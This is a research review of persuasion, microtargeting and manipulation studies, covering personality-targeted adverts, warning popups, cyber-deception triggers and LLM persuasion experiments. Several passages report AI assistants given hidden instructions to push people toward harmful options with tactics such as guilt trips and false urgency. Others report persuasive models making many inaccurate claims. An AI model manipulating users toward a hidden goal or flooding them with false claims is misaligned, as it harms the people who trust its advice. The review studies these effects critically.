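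They then recruited new participants and tested two kinds of target. The hostile target made people treat two groups differently, for example by judging that men earn more than $50,000 and women do not. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the gap between the groups' false positive rates and, separately, the gap between their false negative rates. The helpful target was the best available estimate of the correct answer.

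| Task | People in training data | Accuracy of behaviour model | Hostile target | Effect of hostile target | Effect of helpful target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | Men earn over $50,000, women do not | Less fair (false positives) | More accurate |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | Black defendants will reoffend, white defendants will not | Less fair (false positives) | More accurate |
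| Biased text | 72 | 65% | Democratic-leaning text is biased, Republican-leaning text is not | Less fair (false negatives) | More accurate |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% | Text attacking white people is toxic, text attacking Black people is not | Marginal (false positives, *p* < 0.1) | No significant change |

The hostile explanations therefore had a significant effect in three of the four tasks, but on only one of the two measures in each. Li and Yin's conclusion that such explanations "easily" influence people seems a little strong. The helpful explanations made people significantly more accurate in three tasks. On toxic text, people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time, so there was less room to improve.

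Participants rated the altered explanations much like the ordinary ones, whatever the alterations were meant to achieve. Li and Yin found no significant differences in how transparent, useful or understandable participants found the explanations, or in how much participants trusted the AI. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the changes, but the evidence for this is indirect, since each participant saw only one kind of explanation and the questionnaire did not ask whether anything looked wrong. They suggest that educating people beforehand might protect them, but they did not test this.

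### The target separates help from harm

Li and Yin used the same behaviour model, search and settings to mislead people and to help them, and changed only the target decision *t*. The selfish and fair trustees also learned from the same simulated investor and differed only in how they were scored. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a model of human choice alone whether its owner means to help people or exploit them, and would also need to know what the owner is optimising for.

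But a helpful target is harder to specify than a hostile one. Li and Yin needed to know only the sex of each person being assessed to turn people against women in the income task. Making people more accurate required better answers than the AI's own, which Li and Yin got by combining the AI's recommendation with people's unaided judgement. The combined answers were generally more accurate than either alone, but when one is wrong, the search steers people towards the mistake. Li and Yin could check their target against recorded answers, but no dataset records the right answer for a choice such as whether to keep a newspaper subscription.

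People also had no way of knowing that the helpful version improved their decisions by replacing the AI's explanation with invented numbers. Aside from whether hidden help respects people's autonomy, it is not clear that this help had to be hidden. Li and Yin could have shown people the combined answer openly, but they did not compare the two approaches. They also did not test whether people became any better at judging an AI's advice once the altered explanations stopped.

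Changing a language model's objective may not be enough to change its behaviour. *CogManip* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told models to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first. DeepSeek-V3.2 then used two emotional tactics less, but used some milder ones, including obfuscation, more. GPT-5.4's behaviour barely changed. Neither model had a profile of its user's biases, but the results suggest that an inspector should test how a system behaves as well as read its instructions.

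### Using a hacker's biases against them

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, describe a different kind of defence, in which they modelled hackers' biases to protect the owner of a computer network. Their work was part of ReSCIND, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) quotes the programme's aim of using "well-established cognitive vulnerabilities and human limitations to impede cyber attackers".

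Beltz and colleagues recruited 61 people who had passed a test of hacking skill. Each spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated small-business network of 38 virtual machines, 13 of which lay on the route to the most valuable targets. For 41 of them, the researchers had planted "triggers", fake items meant to set off one of five biases. One machine, for example, had many accounts with names ending in "-adm", which looked like administrator accounts but had no special privileges. Another trigger was a note with login details that might save time but were risky to use. The other 20 hackers attacked the same network without triggers.

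The experiment ran in three rounds between July 2024 and March 2025. The first round had triggers, the second had none, and the third had refined triggers placed where more hackers would come across them (*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, 2025).

Hackers who faced no triggers got further into the network. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.0495), and most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. A clearer difference appeared between the second and third rounds. Hackers without triggers aimed 68% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 50% for hackers with triggers. The triggers also seem to have made hackers easier to spot, since hackers who faced them set off more security alerts on one of the first machines.

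These effects may have little to do with biases. The network without triggers contained none of the planted items, so any interesting distraction might have worked as well, even one that played on no bias. The results for single triggers were mixed. The note with login details seems to have drawn hackers to the machine where they found it. But hackers who came across the fake administrator accounts did not use such accounts significantly more, and did not try to gain extra powers any sooner.

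Beltz and colleagues also built a program that estimates a hacker's biases from network logs. Some of its definitions are debatable. It counts repeating a successful action, or giving up on a failed one, as a sign of base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to how common something is), although both are often sensible. It also treats loss aversion as a preference for less risky actions, whereas the login trigger is based on the assumption that loss aversion makes hackers take a risky shortcut.

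Experts designed the triggers by hand and put them in place before the hackers arrived, so the program did not choose them. Beltz and colleagues say that matching triggers to a hacker's estimated biases is future work. They have therefore not shown that having a hacker's bias profile makes the hacker easier to mislead.

GAMBiT protects one party by making another decide badly. Its triggers are hidden and exploit weaknesses, so they count as manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, though few people would object to misleading an intruder. The triggers also stop working once the hacker recognizes them. A hacker who learned to check what an account can really do before using it would defeat the fake administrator accounts, but the same change would be a success for a tool meant to protect the person it models.

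## How much personal targeting adds to persuasion

A message matched to its reader usually persuades better than one matched to somebody else, but it is less certain to persuade better than a good message written for everybody. Some large experiments found almost no gain over the general message, and in one that found a sizeable gain, all of it came from a single fact about each person. Exposing or hiding someone's profile can remove only the part of a message's effect that came from the profile, so the size of the gain limits how much these defences can help.

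### Adverts for introverts and extraverts

The best-known evidence for targeting comes from three Facebook campaigns that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) describe in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages and topics they had "liked", but not by personality. Matz and colleagues therefore used a database of users who had taken a personality test to pick Likes typical of introverts (such as the television series *Stargate*) or extraverts (such as "Making People Laugh"). They then showed women adverts for a British beauty retailer, some written for extraverts and some for introverts.

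The campaign reached 3.1 million people, and 390 bought something. About 15 in every 100,000 people bought after seeing an advert that matched their personality, compared with about 10 in 100,000 who saw one that didn't. That is a relative gain of 54%, or five extra purchases per 100,000 people. Matching made no difference to how many people clicked.

The second campaign, for a crossword app, matched adverts to people's openness to experience, which is how much someone prefers novelty to convention. People were 31% more likely to install the app after seeing a matched advert. In the third, Matz and colleagues rewrote a puzzle game's advert to suit an audience that was introverted on average. The new version led to about 15% more installations than the company's usual text.

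Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software may have caused some of these differences. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook then decides which members see each advert, and favours people it expects to respond. The people who saw the matched advert may therefore already have been more likely to buy. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that this can threaten the validity of field studies but thought it highly unlikely to explain their pattern of results.

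Delivery was uneven in the crossword campaign. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the matching advert and only 8,926 saw the other one. We would expect such a gap if Facebook's software was choosing who saw each advert, though it doesn't prove that the two groups were different kinds of people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that advertising platforms still show different adverts to different mixes of users, even in their own tools for comparing adverts.

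A retailer may not care whether an advert's wording or its delivery produced a sale, but the difference matters for defence. Learning to recognise adverts written for introverts would not protect someone against software that picks out likely buyers.

### How 2,490 people in 100,000 are "persuaded"

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, avoided the delivery problem by showing adverts to paid volunteers. In their first two studies, 440 and then about 800 people in Britain each rated how persuasive they found ten real political adverts from Facebook. A language model had scored each advert by how much its text should appeal to people high in openness. The volunteers took an openness test, and Simchon and colleagues calculated the mismatch between each person *i* and advert *j*:

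mismatch = |*z*(openness of *i*) − *z*(openness of *j*)|

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below average. If a reader is one standard deviation above average and the advert is one standard deviation below, the mismatch is 2. Each unit of mismatch lowered ratings by 0.07 or 0.08 on a five-point scale.

Simchon and colleagues then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite each advert in one version for people high in openness and another for people low in it. With ChatGPT's versions, each unit of mismatch lowered ratings by 0.03, less than half the effect for the original adverts. With GPT-3's versions, the drop was 0.01, which was not quite statistically significant.

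To show what such small effects could mean in an election, they simulated 100,000 responses. Reducing the mismatch from its median to zero moved 2,490 of them across the midpoint of the scale, and going from the worst possible match to the best moved 11,405.

A small shift in ratings can produce a figure like this. If ratings formed a bell curve centred on the midpoint, with a standard deviation of one point, raising every rating by 0.06 would move about 2,400 people in 100,000 from finding an advert very slightly unpersuasive to finding it very slightly persuasive. The figure also depends on the sender knowing everyone's openness, writing a perfect match for each person and getting everyone to read it.

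A person who rates an advert as persuasive may not have changed their mind, let alone their vote. Simchon and colleagues defend their measure by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes or intentions at *r* = 0.41. That correlation is real but leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that pop-up warnings did not eliminate the advantage of targeted adverts, so the effect may be hard to remove.

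### Targeting against a good general message

A campaign that doesn't target people would send everyone the advert that works best overall. *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, compares targeting with this approach, which is a tougher test than comparing it with mismatched adverts. According to MIT News, the researchers first showed more than 23,000 Americans video adverts about an immigration bill or universal basic income. They used the results to train a model to choose the best advert for each type of person, then tested its choices on another 5,000 people.

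Choosing each person's advert by one attribute, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advert. Using more attributes, up to four, brought no extra benefit. The gain varied a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a different kind of campaign.

Tappin and colleagues chose among existing adverts. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) instead had GPT-4 write a new 200-word message for each reader. They recruited 8,587 Americans and gave GPT-4 between one and nine facts about most of them, such as age, occupation, religion and party. Other participants read a message written without personal information, or one tailored to false information about them.

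The general message moved people's views by an average of 6.2 percentage points, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. The gap between the general and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance, but the general message was significantly better on two of the four issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO. Tailoring a message to nine facts about the reader worked no better than tailoring it to one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the strongest arguments may appeal to most people regardless of background, or that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes that put readers off.

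Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz replied that nobody should expect much from simple demographic facts, and that psychological traits would do better. They could point to *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than general ones, across seven experiments with 1,788 people. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race, age and sex do shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can get data on them. They also agreed that a null result with one model and one prompt does not show that personalisation never works.

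### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compares personalisation with other ways of making a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how many percentage points each method added on average.

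| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
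| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of using personal data to make a model more persuasive. The data increased persuasion slightly but reliably, by no more than one point with any method. In the simplest method, the model saw the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts in training.

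The reward model is a second program that predicts, from the conversation so far, how far a person's opinion will move. Hackenburg and colleagues built it by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o.

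This kind of reward model is a bias model in the broad sense, but it worked almost as well without any prior information about the individual, much like the hand-written rule in Dezfouli's choice game.

The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than before.

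### Ten-minute debates

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect of personal data. In the study, 900 Americans each argued a randomly assigned side of a social or political question for about ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents, human and AI, received the participant's sex, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

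The odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data than when it was a human without it. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81). Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. The two estimates imply that the data raised GPT-4's odds by around half, an effect that was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). Humans who received the data were no more persuasive, though they had only minutes to work out how to use it.

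The debates also tended to harden people's views in favour of the side they had to argue, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with access to their personal data. So part of GPT-4's advantage when it had that data may come from avoiding a backlash that the debate format produced.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Simchon and colleagues asked how persuasive an advert seemed, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions. An advert can seem persuasive without changing opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) points to a similar gap in experiments on charitable giving, where a chatbot's personality or emotional language changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change what they gave.

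The choice of comparison message probably matters more. Hackenburg and Margetts' tailored messages did 1.7 points better than wrongly tailored ones and 1.4 points worse than general ones, though neither difference was significant. The same messages could therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) also tested all three kinds, using short appeals for cancer charities written by people and by GPT-4.5. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse in the first experiment, but correct tailoring helped only in the second.

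The gain from targeting in Matz's beauty campaign also shrinks when the comparison is with showing everyone the better advert. The advert for introverts sold better overall than the one for extraverts. Judging from the published figures, showing it to everyone would have produced about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 when each group saw its own advert. Targeting therefore increased purchases by about 11%, not 54%, and with so few purchases even the 11% could be due to chance. In the crossword campaign, the advert for people low in openness did at least as well as the other advert with both groups, so targeting had no advantage over showing that advert to everyone.

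Salvi and colleagues may have found a larger effect from targeting because their persuader had little space. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to be selective about its arguments. They found no difference in style between the debates with and without personal data, and suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised. A chatbot that can make 25 claims has less need to be selective, because one of them will probably suit the listener anyway. People also reveal their objections during a conversation, so even a model without a profile can respond to them.

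Length can't be the whole explanation, though, since Hackenburg and Margetts' messages were also short. Conversation doesn't always help either. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single general message.

None of these experiments tested messages aimed at a person's biases, where the gain could be larger or smaller.

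### Newer models against champion debaters

In 2025, Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than ordinary people only when it had personal data about the person it was trying to persuade. Newer models no longer need that data. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people. They told the models to argue by supplying information, which had worked best in 2025 and requires no personal data. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, ordinary people by 4.7, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3.

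Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Across all groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion (*R*² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People mostly could not tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

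Claude Opus 4.6 also increased donations more than professional fundraisers did. After talking to Claude, people gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 7 pence.

Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had vanished after about four and a half months. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day may face another attempt to persuade them within those months.

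These results suggest that, for a defender, the profile matters less than the flow of claims. A tool that checks claims or limits how many arrive at once would not need a profile. The 2026 experiments suggest that such a limit would reduce AI's persuasive power by about a third.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied advice from AI assistants with hidden goals. Its 233 participants considered imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. One assistant tried to help, another had hidden instructions to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

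In purchasing decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). In emotional decisions, they did so in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the helpful one. The study had no group without an assistant, so these differences combine the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Participants also had nothing at stake in their choices, which may have made them more willing to follow the advice.

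The psychological tactics therefore added little to the effect of the hidden goal. Sabour and colleagues also found no strong signs of who was most at risk. Lower self-esteem was weakly associated with more harmful choices about purchases, and greater trust in AI was not a statistically significant predictor.

Most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. In the purchase decisions, 13% of those who talked to the assistant without a list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 29% of those whose assistant had the list. Yet the two groups switched to harmful options about equally often. Participants who noticed the signs may still have resisted better than those who didn't, but the group figures don't show whether they did.

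## Showing people the trait that an advert targets

If an advert works partly because it suits the reader's personality, a defender could tell the reader so. Researchers have tried teaching people where they stand on the personality trait that an advert targets, so that they can spot matching adverts themselves. This made people much better at recognising adverts aimed at them, but nobody checked whether it made the adverts less persuasive. Researchers have also tried putting a warning on top of matching adverts, which barely changed how persuasive people found the adverts.

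### Learning that you are an introvert

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) reused ten adverts from Matz and colleagues' campaign for a beauty retailer. Five adverts were aimed at extraverts (e.g. "Love the spotlight") and five at introverts (e.g. "Beauty doesn't have to shout"). In the first experiment, 284 women in Britain aged 18 to 40 judged, one advert at a time, whether it was targeted at them.

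Beforehand, about half the women answered eight questions about how extraverted they were. They then saw a screen with the result, "You are introverted" or "You are extraverted", and how many people out of 100 were more and less extraverted than they were. They had to stay on that screen for a minute. The other women went through the same steps with a questionnaire about how readily they use technology, which was unrelated to the adverts.

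The second experiment, with 544 women, tested which part of this procedure mattered. Nobody saw her score before judging the adverts. Some women read a description of extraversion and answered the questions, while others only read the description. Two more groups did the same for technology. A woman who guessed at random would be right half the time.

| Before judging the adverts | Extraversion | Technology (control) |
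|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, score and description (experiment 1) | 90% | 64% |
| Questionnaire and description, no score (experiment 2) | 83% | 67% |
| Description only (experiment 2) | 72% | 70% |

Reading a description of the trait did not help, but adding a questionnaire about oneself produced a gain of about 10 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 20). But women who were only moderately extraverted gained nothing from the questionnaire alone and seem to have needed the score as well.

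Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues conclude that a company can show users what information it holds about them, as Google and Facebook do, without helping them see how a particular advert is meant to influence them.

### An easier task than the real one

The women had a lot of help that someone scrolling through a website wouldn't have. They knew from the instructions that every advert targeted some personality type, so they only had to decide whether it was theirs. The extraversion groups also knew which trait to think about. The experiments included no untargeted adverts, so they can't show how often a woman with this training would wrongly suspect one.

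The scoring may also have exaggerated the benefit of feedback. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues used each woman's questionnaire result to decide which answers were correct, and in the first experiment they had just shown her that result. A woman who scored slightly above the middle might think of herself as quiet. Without feedback, she would say that the adverts for introverts were aimed at her, and the researchers would mark her wrong. After reading "You are extraverted", she would choose the adverts for extraverts and get full marks, though she would be no better at judging whom an advert targets.

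This explanation fits some of the results. In Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' more detailed analysis, moderately extraverted women in the control group did badly, which left a lot of room for improvement. But the explanation can't account for the whole effect, because feedback also helped women who were clearly introverted or extraverted, and the questionnaire helped women who hadn't seen a score.

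A real advertiser would also target people using its own guesses about their traits, which may be wrong. If a retailer's software misclassifies an introvert as an extravert, she will get adverts aimed at extraverts, and knowing her true score won't help her recognise that they are targeted.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues checked that each woman understood the difference between an advert "targeted towards my personality type" and one "appealing to me". They did not ask whether the women liked the adverts or would buy anything. They also did not test whether people who can spot targeted adverts are less swayed by them, which they left to later research.

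### A program that looks for a match

Few people will analyse every advert, so a defender might have software do it. The software would need to judge what sort of person a text appeals to. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, built such a program using posts from Reddit communities where people publish short stories and comment on each other's.

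They built it in two steps. First, they trained a language model to predict 1,105 users' personality test results from comments those users had written. Its predictions correlated with the test scores at *r* = 0.33 on average, and at 0.39 for openness to experience. They then used this model to estimate the personalities of 10,050 other users, and trained a second model to predict those estimates from a story that each user had commented on favourably. The second model estimates the personality of the people who would choose to read any given text.

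The model predicts users' personality traits rather poorly. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* reports that, among 939 users, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.10 with actual test scores for openness and no correlation for extraversion. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. The model did better at sorting adverts. From more than 1,500 political adverts, the researchers took 20 that it had scored very high on openness and 20 that it had scored very low. Fifty people rated these adverts and broadly agreed with the model.

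The researchers imagined a browser extension that would gradually learn its user's personality and raise an alert when a political advert seemed to be aimed at that personality. But a match is weak evidence of targeting, because an advert written for the general public will suit some readers by chance, and the extension would warn all of them. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody knows how widely campaigns target people by personality.

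### Fifteen adverts, five warnings

Carrella and colleagues tested whether such alerts would work. They used the model to score the adverts but measured each participant's openness with a questionnaire, so they had better information about the reader than a browser extension would. They also chose each person's adverts themselves, which made the warnings accurate.

The participants were people whose openness was in the top or bottom 30%. Each person rated the persuasiveness of 15 real political adverts, with pictures and the advertiser's name removed, on a five-point scale. Ten of the adverts matched the person's openness and five did not. A popup covered five of the matching adverts, chosen at random, until the person closed it.

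In the first experiment, with 666 people, the popup included a short explanation of microtargeting and its dangers. For the second, with 432 people, Carrella and colleagues moved the explanation into the instructions and told participants that a browser extension had compared the text with their personality test. The new, shorter popup said that the advert "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that microtargeting was the likely reason. The third experiment repeated the second with 669 people who had never taken part in the group's research.

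The table gives the average ratings, then the differences that Carrella and colleagues estimated from their statistical model. Dividing the effect of the warning by the advantage of matching adverts gives the share of that advantage that the warning removed.

| People | No match | Match with warning | Match without warning | Effect of warning (95% interval) | Advantage of matching | Share removed |
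|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 | −0.026 (−0.097 to 0.044) | 0.215 | 12% |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 | −0.033 (−0.106 to 0.039) | 0.149 | 22% |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 | −0.063 (−0.126 to −0.001) | 0.171 | 37% |

Matching adverts were significantly more persuasive in all three experiments. The warning had a statistically significant effect only in the third, and only just (*p* = 0.046).

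### Weak or useless?

Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful effect, based on an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. The researcher chooses a margin around zero and treats the effect as practically zero if its 90% interval lies entirely inside that margin. Carrella and colleagues used their software's default margin, a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings, which came to 0.126 points on either side of zero. The interval for the warning's effect lay inside this margin in all three experiments.

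But 0.126 points is a lot when the advantage of matching adverts is only 0.149 to 0.215 points. It is 59% of that advantage in the first experiment, 85% in the second and 74% in the third. A popup could therefore remove half of the advantage and still count as practically useless, if the experiment measured its effect precisely enough.

The statistical power calculations have the same problem. Carrella and colleagues report that each experiment had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the rating of matching adverts. A 5% fall is about 0.14 points, or 62% to 92% of the advantage. The experiments were therefore likely to detect a warning that removed most of the advantage, but less likely to detect one that removed a quarter of it.

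Taken together, the three experiments suggest that the popup warning removed roughly a quarter of the advantage of matching adverts. Averaging the results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives an effect of about −0.04 points, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to just below zero. The average advantage of matching adverts is about 0.18 points, so the warning may have removed almost none of it or nearly half. This calculation is rough because it treats the advantage as known exactly and assumes that different people took part in each experiment. The results are good evidence that this popup had only a weak effect, but they don't establish that it was useless.

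Comparing matched adverts with mismatched ones probably makes the warning look less effective. Carrella and colleagues chose people from the extremes of openness, so the mismatched adverts would mostly have suited the opposite type. Part of the 0.18 points may therefore come from the mismatched adverts' weak appeal. If the comparison had been with a good general advert, the same popup might have removed a larger share of the difference.

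These ratings, too, show how persuasive an advert seemed, not whether anyone changed their mind. The scale included whether people liked an advert and would click on it. Carrella and colleagues defend it by citing research in which people who found anti-vaping adverts more persuasive were less susceptible to vaping much later. They accept that a warning might reduce clicks or sharing without changing the ratings, but they measured neither clicks nor sharing.

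### When a warning sounds like a recommendation

Carrella and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the popup as confirmation that the advert suited them. This is plausible, because a shop could use almost the same words as the popup to recommend a product.

Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, argue that an advert chosen from someone's online behaviour acts as a label, because it implies that the advertiser sees them as a certain kind of person. In one of their experiments, described in Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016), 188 students spent ten minutes online and then saw an advert for a restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Students who were told that their browsing had prompted the advert were more likely to think it implied that they had sophisticated tastes, and were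 more willing to buy a discount voucher. Those who thought the advert was based on their age and sex were no more willing to buy one than those who got no explanation.

In another of these experiments, people who believed they were shown an advert for a green product because of their browsing saw themselves as greener and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. In The Conversation, the researchers compare this to a classic study in which people who had given to charity were more likely to give again if someone called them charitable. But the label had to be plausible. Adverts for outdoor products did not change how people with no interest in the outdoors saw themselves.

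This is a problem for any defence based on showing people their profiles, because an accurate profile is also the most plausible label. Someone who reads that they are open to new experiences may enjoy the description and warm to the advert that fits it. But Carrella and colleagues did not ask participants how they understood the popup, so they can't say how many took it this way.

### Where the information came from

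People sometimes turn against an advert when they learn why they are seeing it. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, first asked 149 people about 30 ways in which Facebook might choose adverts for them. People objected more to the use of their activity on other websites than to the use of their activity on Facebook, and more to the use of facts Facebook had guessed about them than of facts they had given it.

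In the next experiment, 449 people browsed a list of films and then saw an advert for an online bookshop. For some, a note next to the advert explained how it had been chosen. On a seven-point scale, interest in the bookshop averaged 3.87 without a note and 3.56 when the note mentioned clicks on the same site, a difference that could be due to chance. When the note mentioned clicks on another website, interest fell to 2.83. In a similar experiment with an art gallery, interest fell from 2.96 to 2.52 when the note said the advert was based on information the researchers had inferred. A note about information that people had supplied made no significant difference.

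The drop for the bookshop is about 0.6 standard deviations, whereas Carrella and colleagues' popup reduced ratings by 0.05 at most. Their popup may have had a weaker effect because participants had little to object to. The instructions explained that the personality scores came from participants' own answers to earlier surveys on the same platform, which Carrella and colleagues also mention as a possible reason. A popup about a profile that a company had secretly compiled might have reduced ratings more.

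That wouldn't make it a good defence against manipulation, though. The people who lost interest in the bookshop had seen the same advert as everyone else, which wasn't written to suit their personality. They were reacting to the use of their data, and may have passed up books they would have liked. If an advertiser exploited a weakness using only what people had told it, they wouldn't react this way.

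Kim and colleagues think privacy concerns explain the drop in interest. Their evidence for this explanation is shaky, because they report the same estimate and standard error in three experiments, which looks like a copying mistake. The evidence for the drop itself does not depend on those figures.

These results are harder to reconcile with those of Summers and colleagues, who found that mentioning a person's browsing made an advert more effective. Unlike the bookshop's advert, the restaurant's implied something flattering about the people who received it. The bookshop's note also stressed that the clicks came from a third party's website. Either difference might explain the opposite results, but neither group of researchers tested this.

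Kim and colleagues also found that disclosure can help the seller. They ran a test on a website where members of a loyalty scheme spend their points, changing the heading "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" for some of the 9,079 visitors. Clicks on the recommended products rose from about 9% to 10%, and spending on them rose by more than a third, though this increase was only just statistically significant. On a second company's site, with 1,862 visitors, a heading about "what you've shared with us" raised clicks from 8% to 12% but had no significant effect on spending. A company that can choose what to disclose could use disclosure to sell more.

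### The experiment that would connect them

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues tested whether people could detect targeted adverts, and Carrella and colleagues tested whether such adverts persuaded people, but neither study measured both. So nobody knows whether the women who recognised 90% of the adverts would have bought less of what they advertised. The popup experiments give some reason for doubt, because the popup identified the targeted adverts for people, who still rated them almost as highly as before.

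But that comparison isn't quite fair to the training. A popup shows that there is a match without naming the trait or explaining how the advert uses it. It also gives no reason to doubt the advert's claims, so a reader who judged the advert on its argument would have no cause to change their rating. A woman who knows she is an introvert, and sees that "Beauty doesn't have to shout" was written for introverts, can at least ask whether she would want the product without the slogan.

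Carrella and colleagues recommend testing popups together with the kind of boost Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues used. It is not clear whether anyone has done so. A good test would give some people their score, some the popup, some both and some neither. It would include adverts written for a general audience, to show whether people had become suspicious of adverts in general. It would also measure what people bought or believed afterwards, as well as what they noticed.

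### Changing the profile instead

People who can't resist a well-targeted advert may still be able to make themselves harder to target. Facebook lets users see the interests it has inferred about them, delete them, and stop advertisers from using details such as their job or relationship status. *I Know I'm Being Observed* (Smith, Carson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether showing people their profiles would lead them to use these controls. Meta, which owns Facebook, partly funded the research.

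They randomly assigned 127 people, mostly students at one American university, to watch one of three videos. One was about Antarctica. Another told a story about a student who missed job adverts because of the university's religious affiliation, and explained how to change Facebook's advertising settings. The third was like the second but also showed the viewer's own profile, including political and religious interests that Facebook had inferred. Everyone then had to find the settings page, with help if necessary, so people in all three groups knew where it was.

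Over the next ten weeks, people who watched the general video had 3.6 times the odds of changing at least one setting compared with those who watched the video about Antarctica. For people who watched the video with the personal profile, the odds were 6.5 times as high as for the Antarctica group. With so few people, the difference between the general and personal videos could be due to chance. But only the personal video significantly increased the odds of deleting inferred interests (4.7 times) or restricting the use of personal details (4.3 times). The general video mainly led people to ask for fewer adverts on topics such as alcohol, which limits what they see without changing how advertisers use their data.

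Half of those who changed their settings after seeing their own profile did so only after leaving the laboratory, so they probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. People also reacted to Facebook posts, for instance by liking them, 28% less often after the general video and 35% less often after the personal one. That gives Facebook less to learn from, but some people may have given up something they enjoyed.

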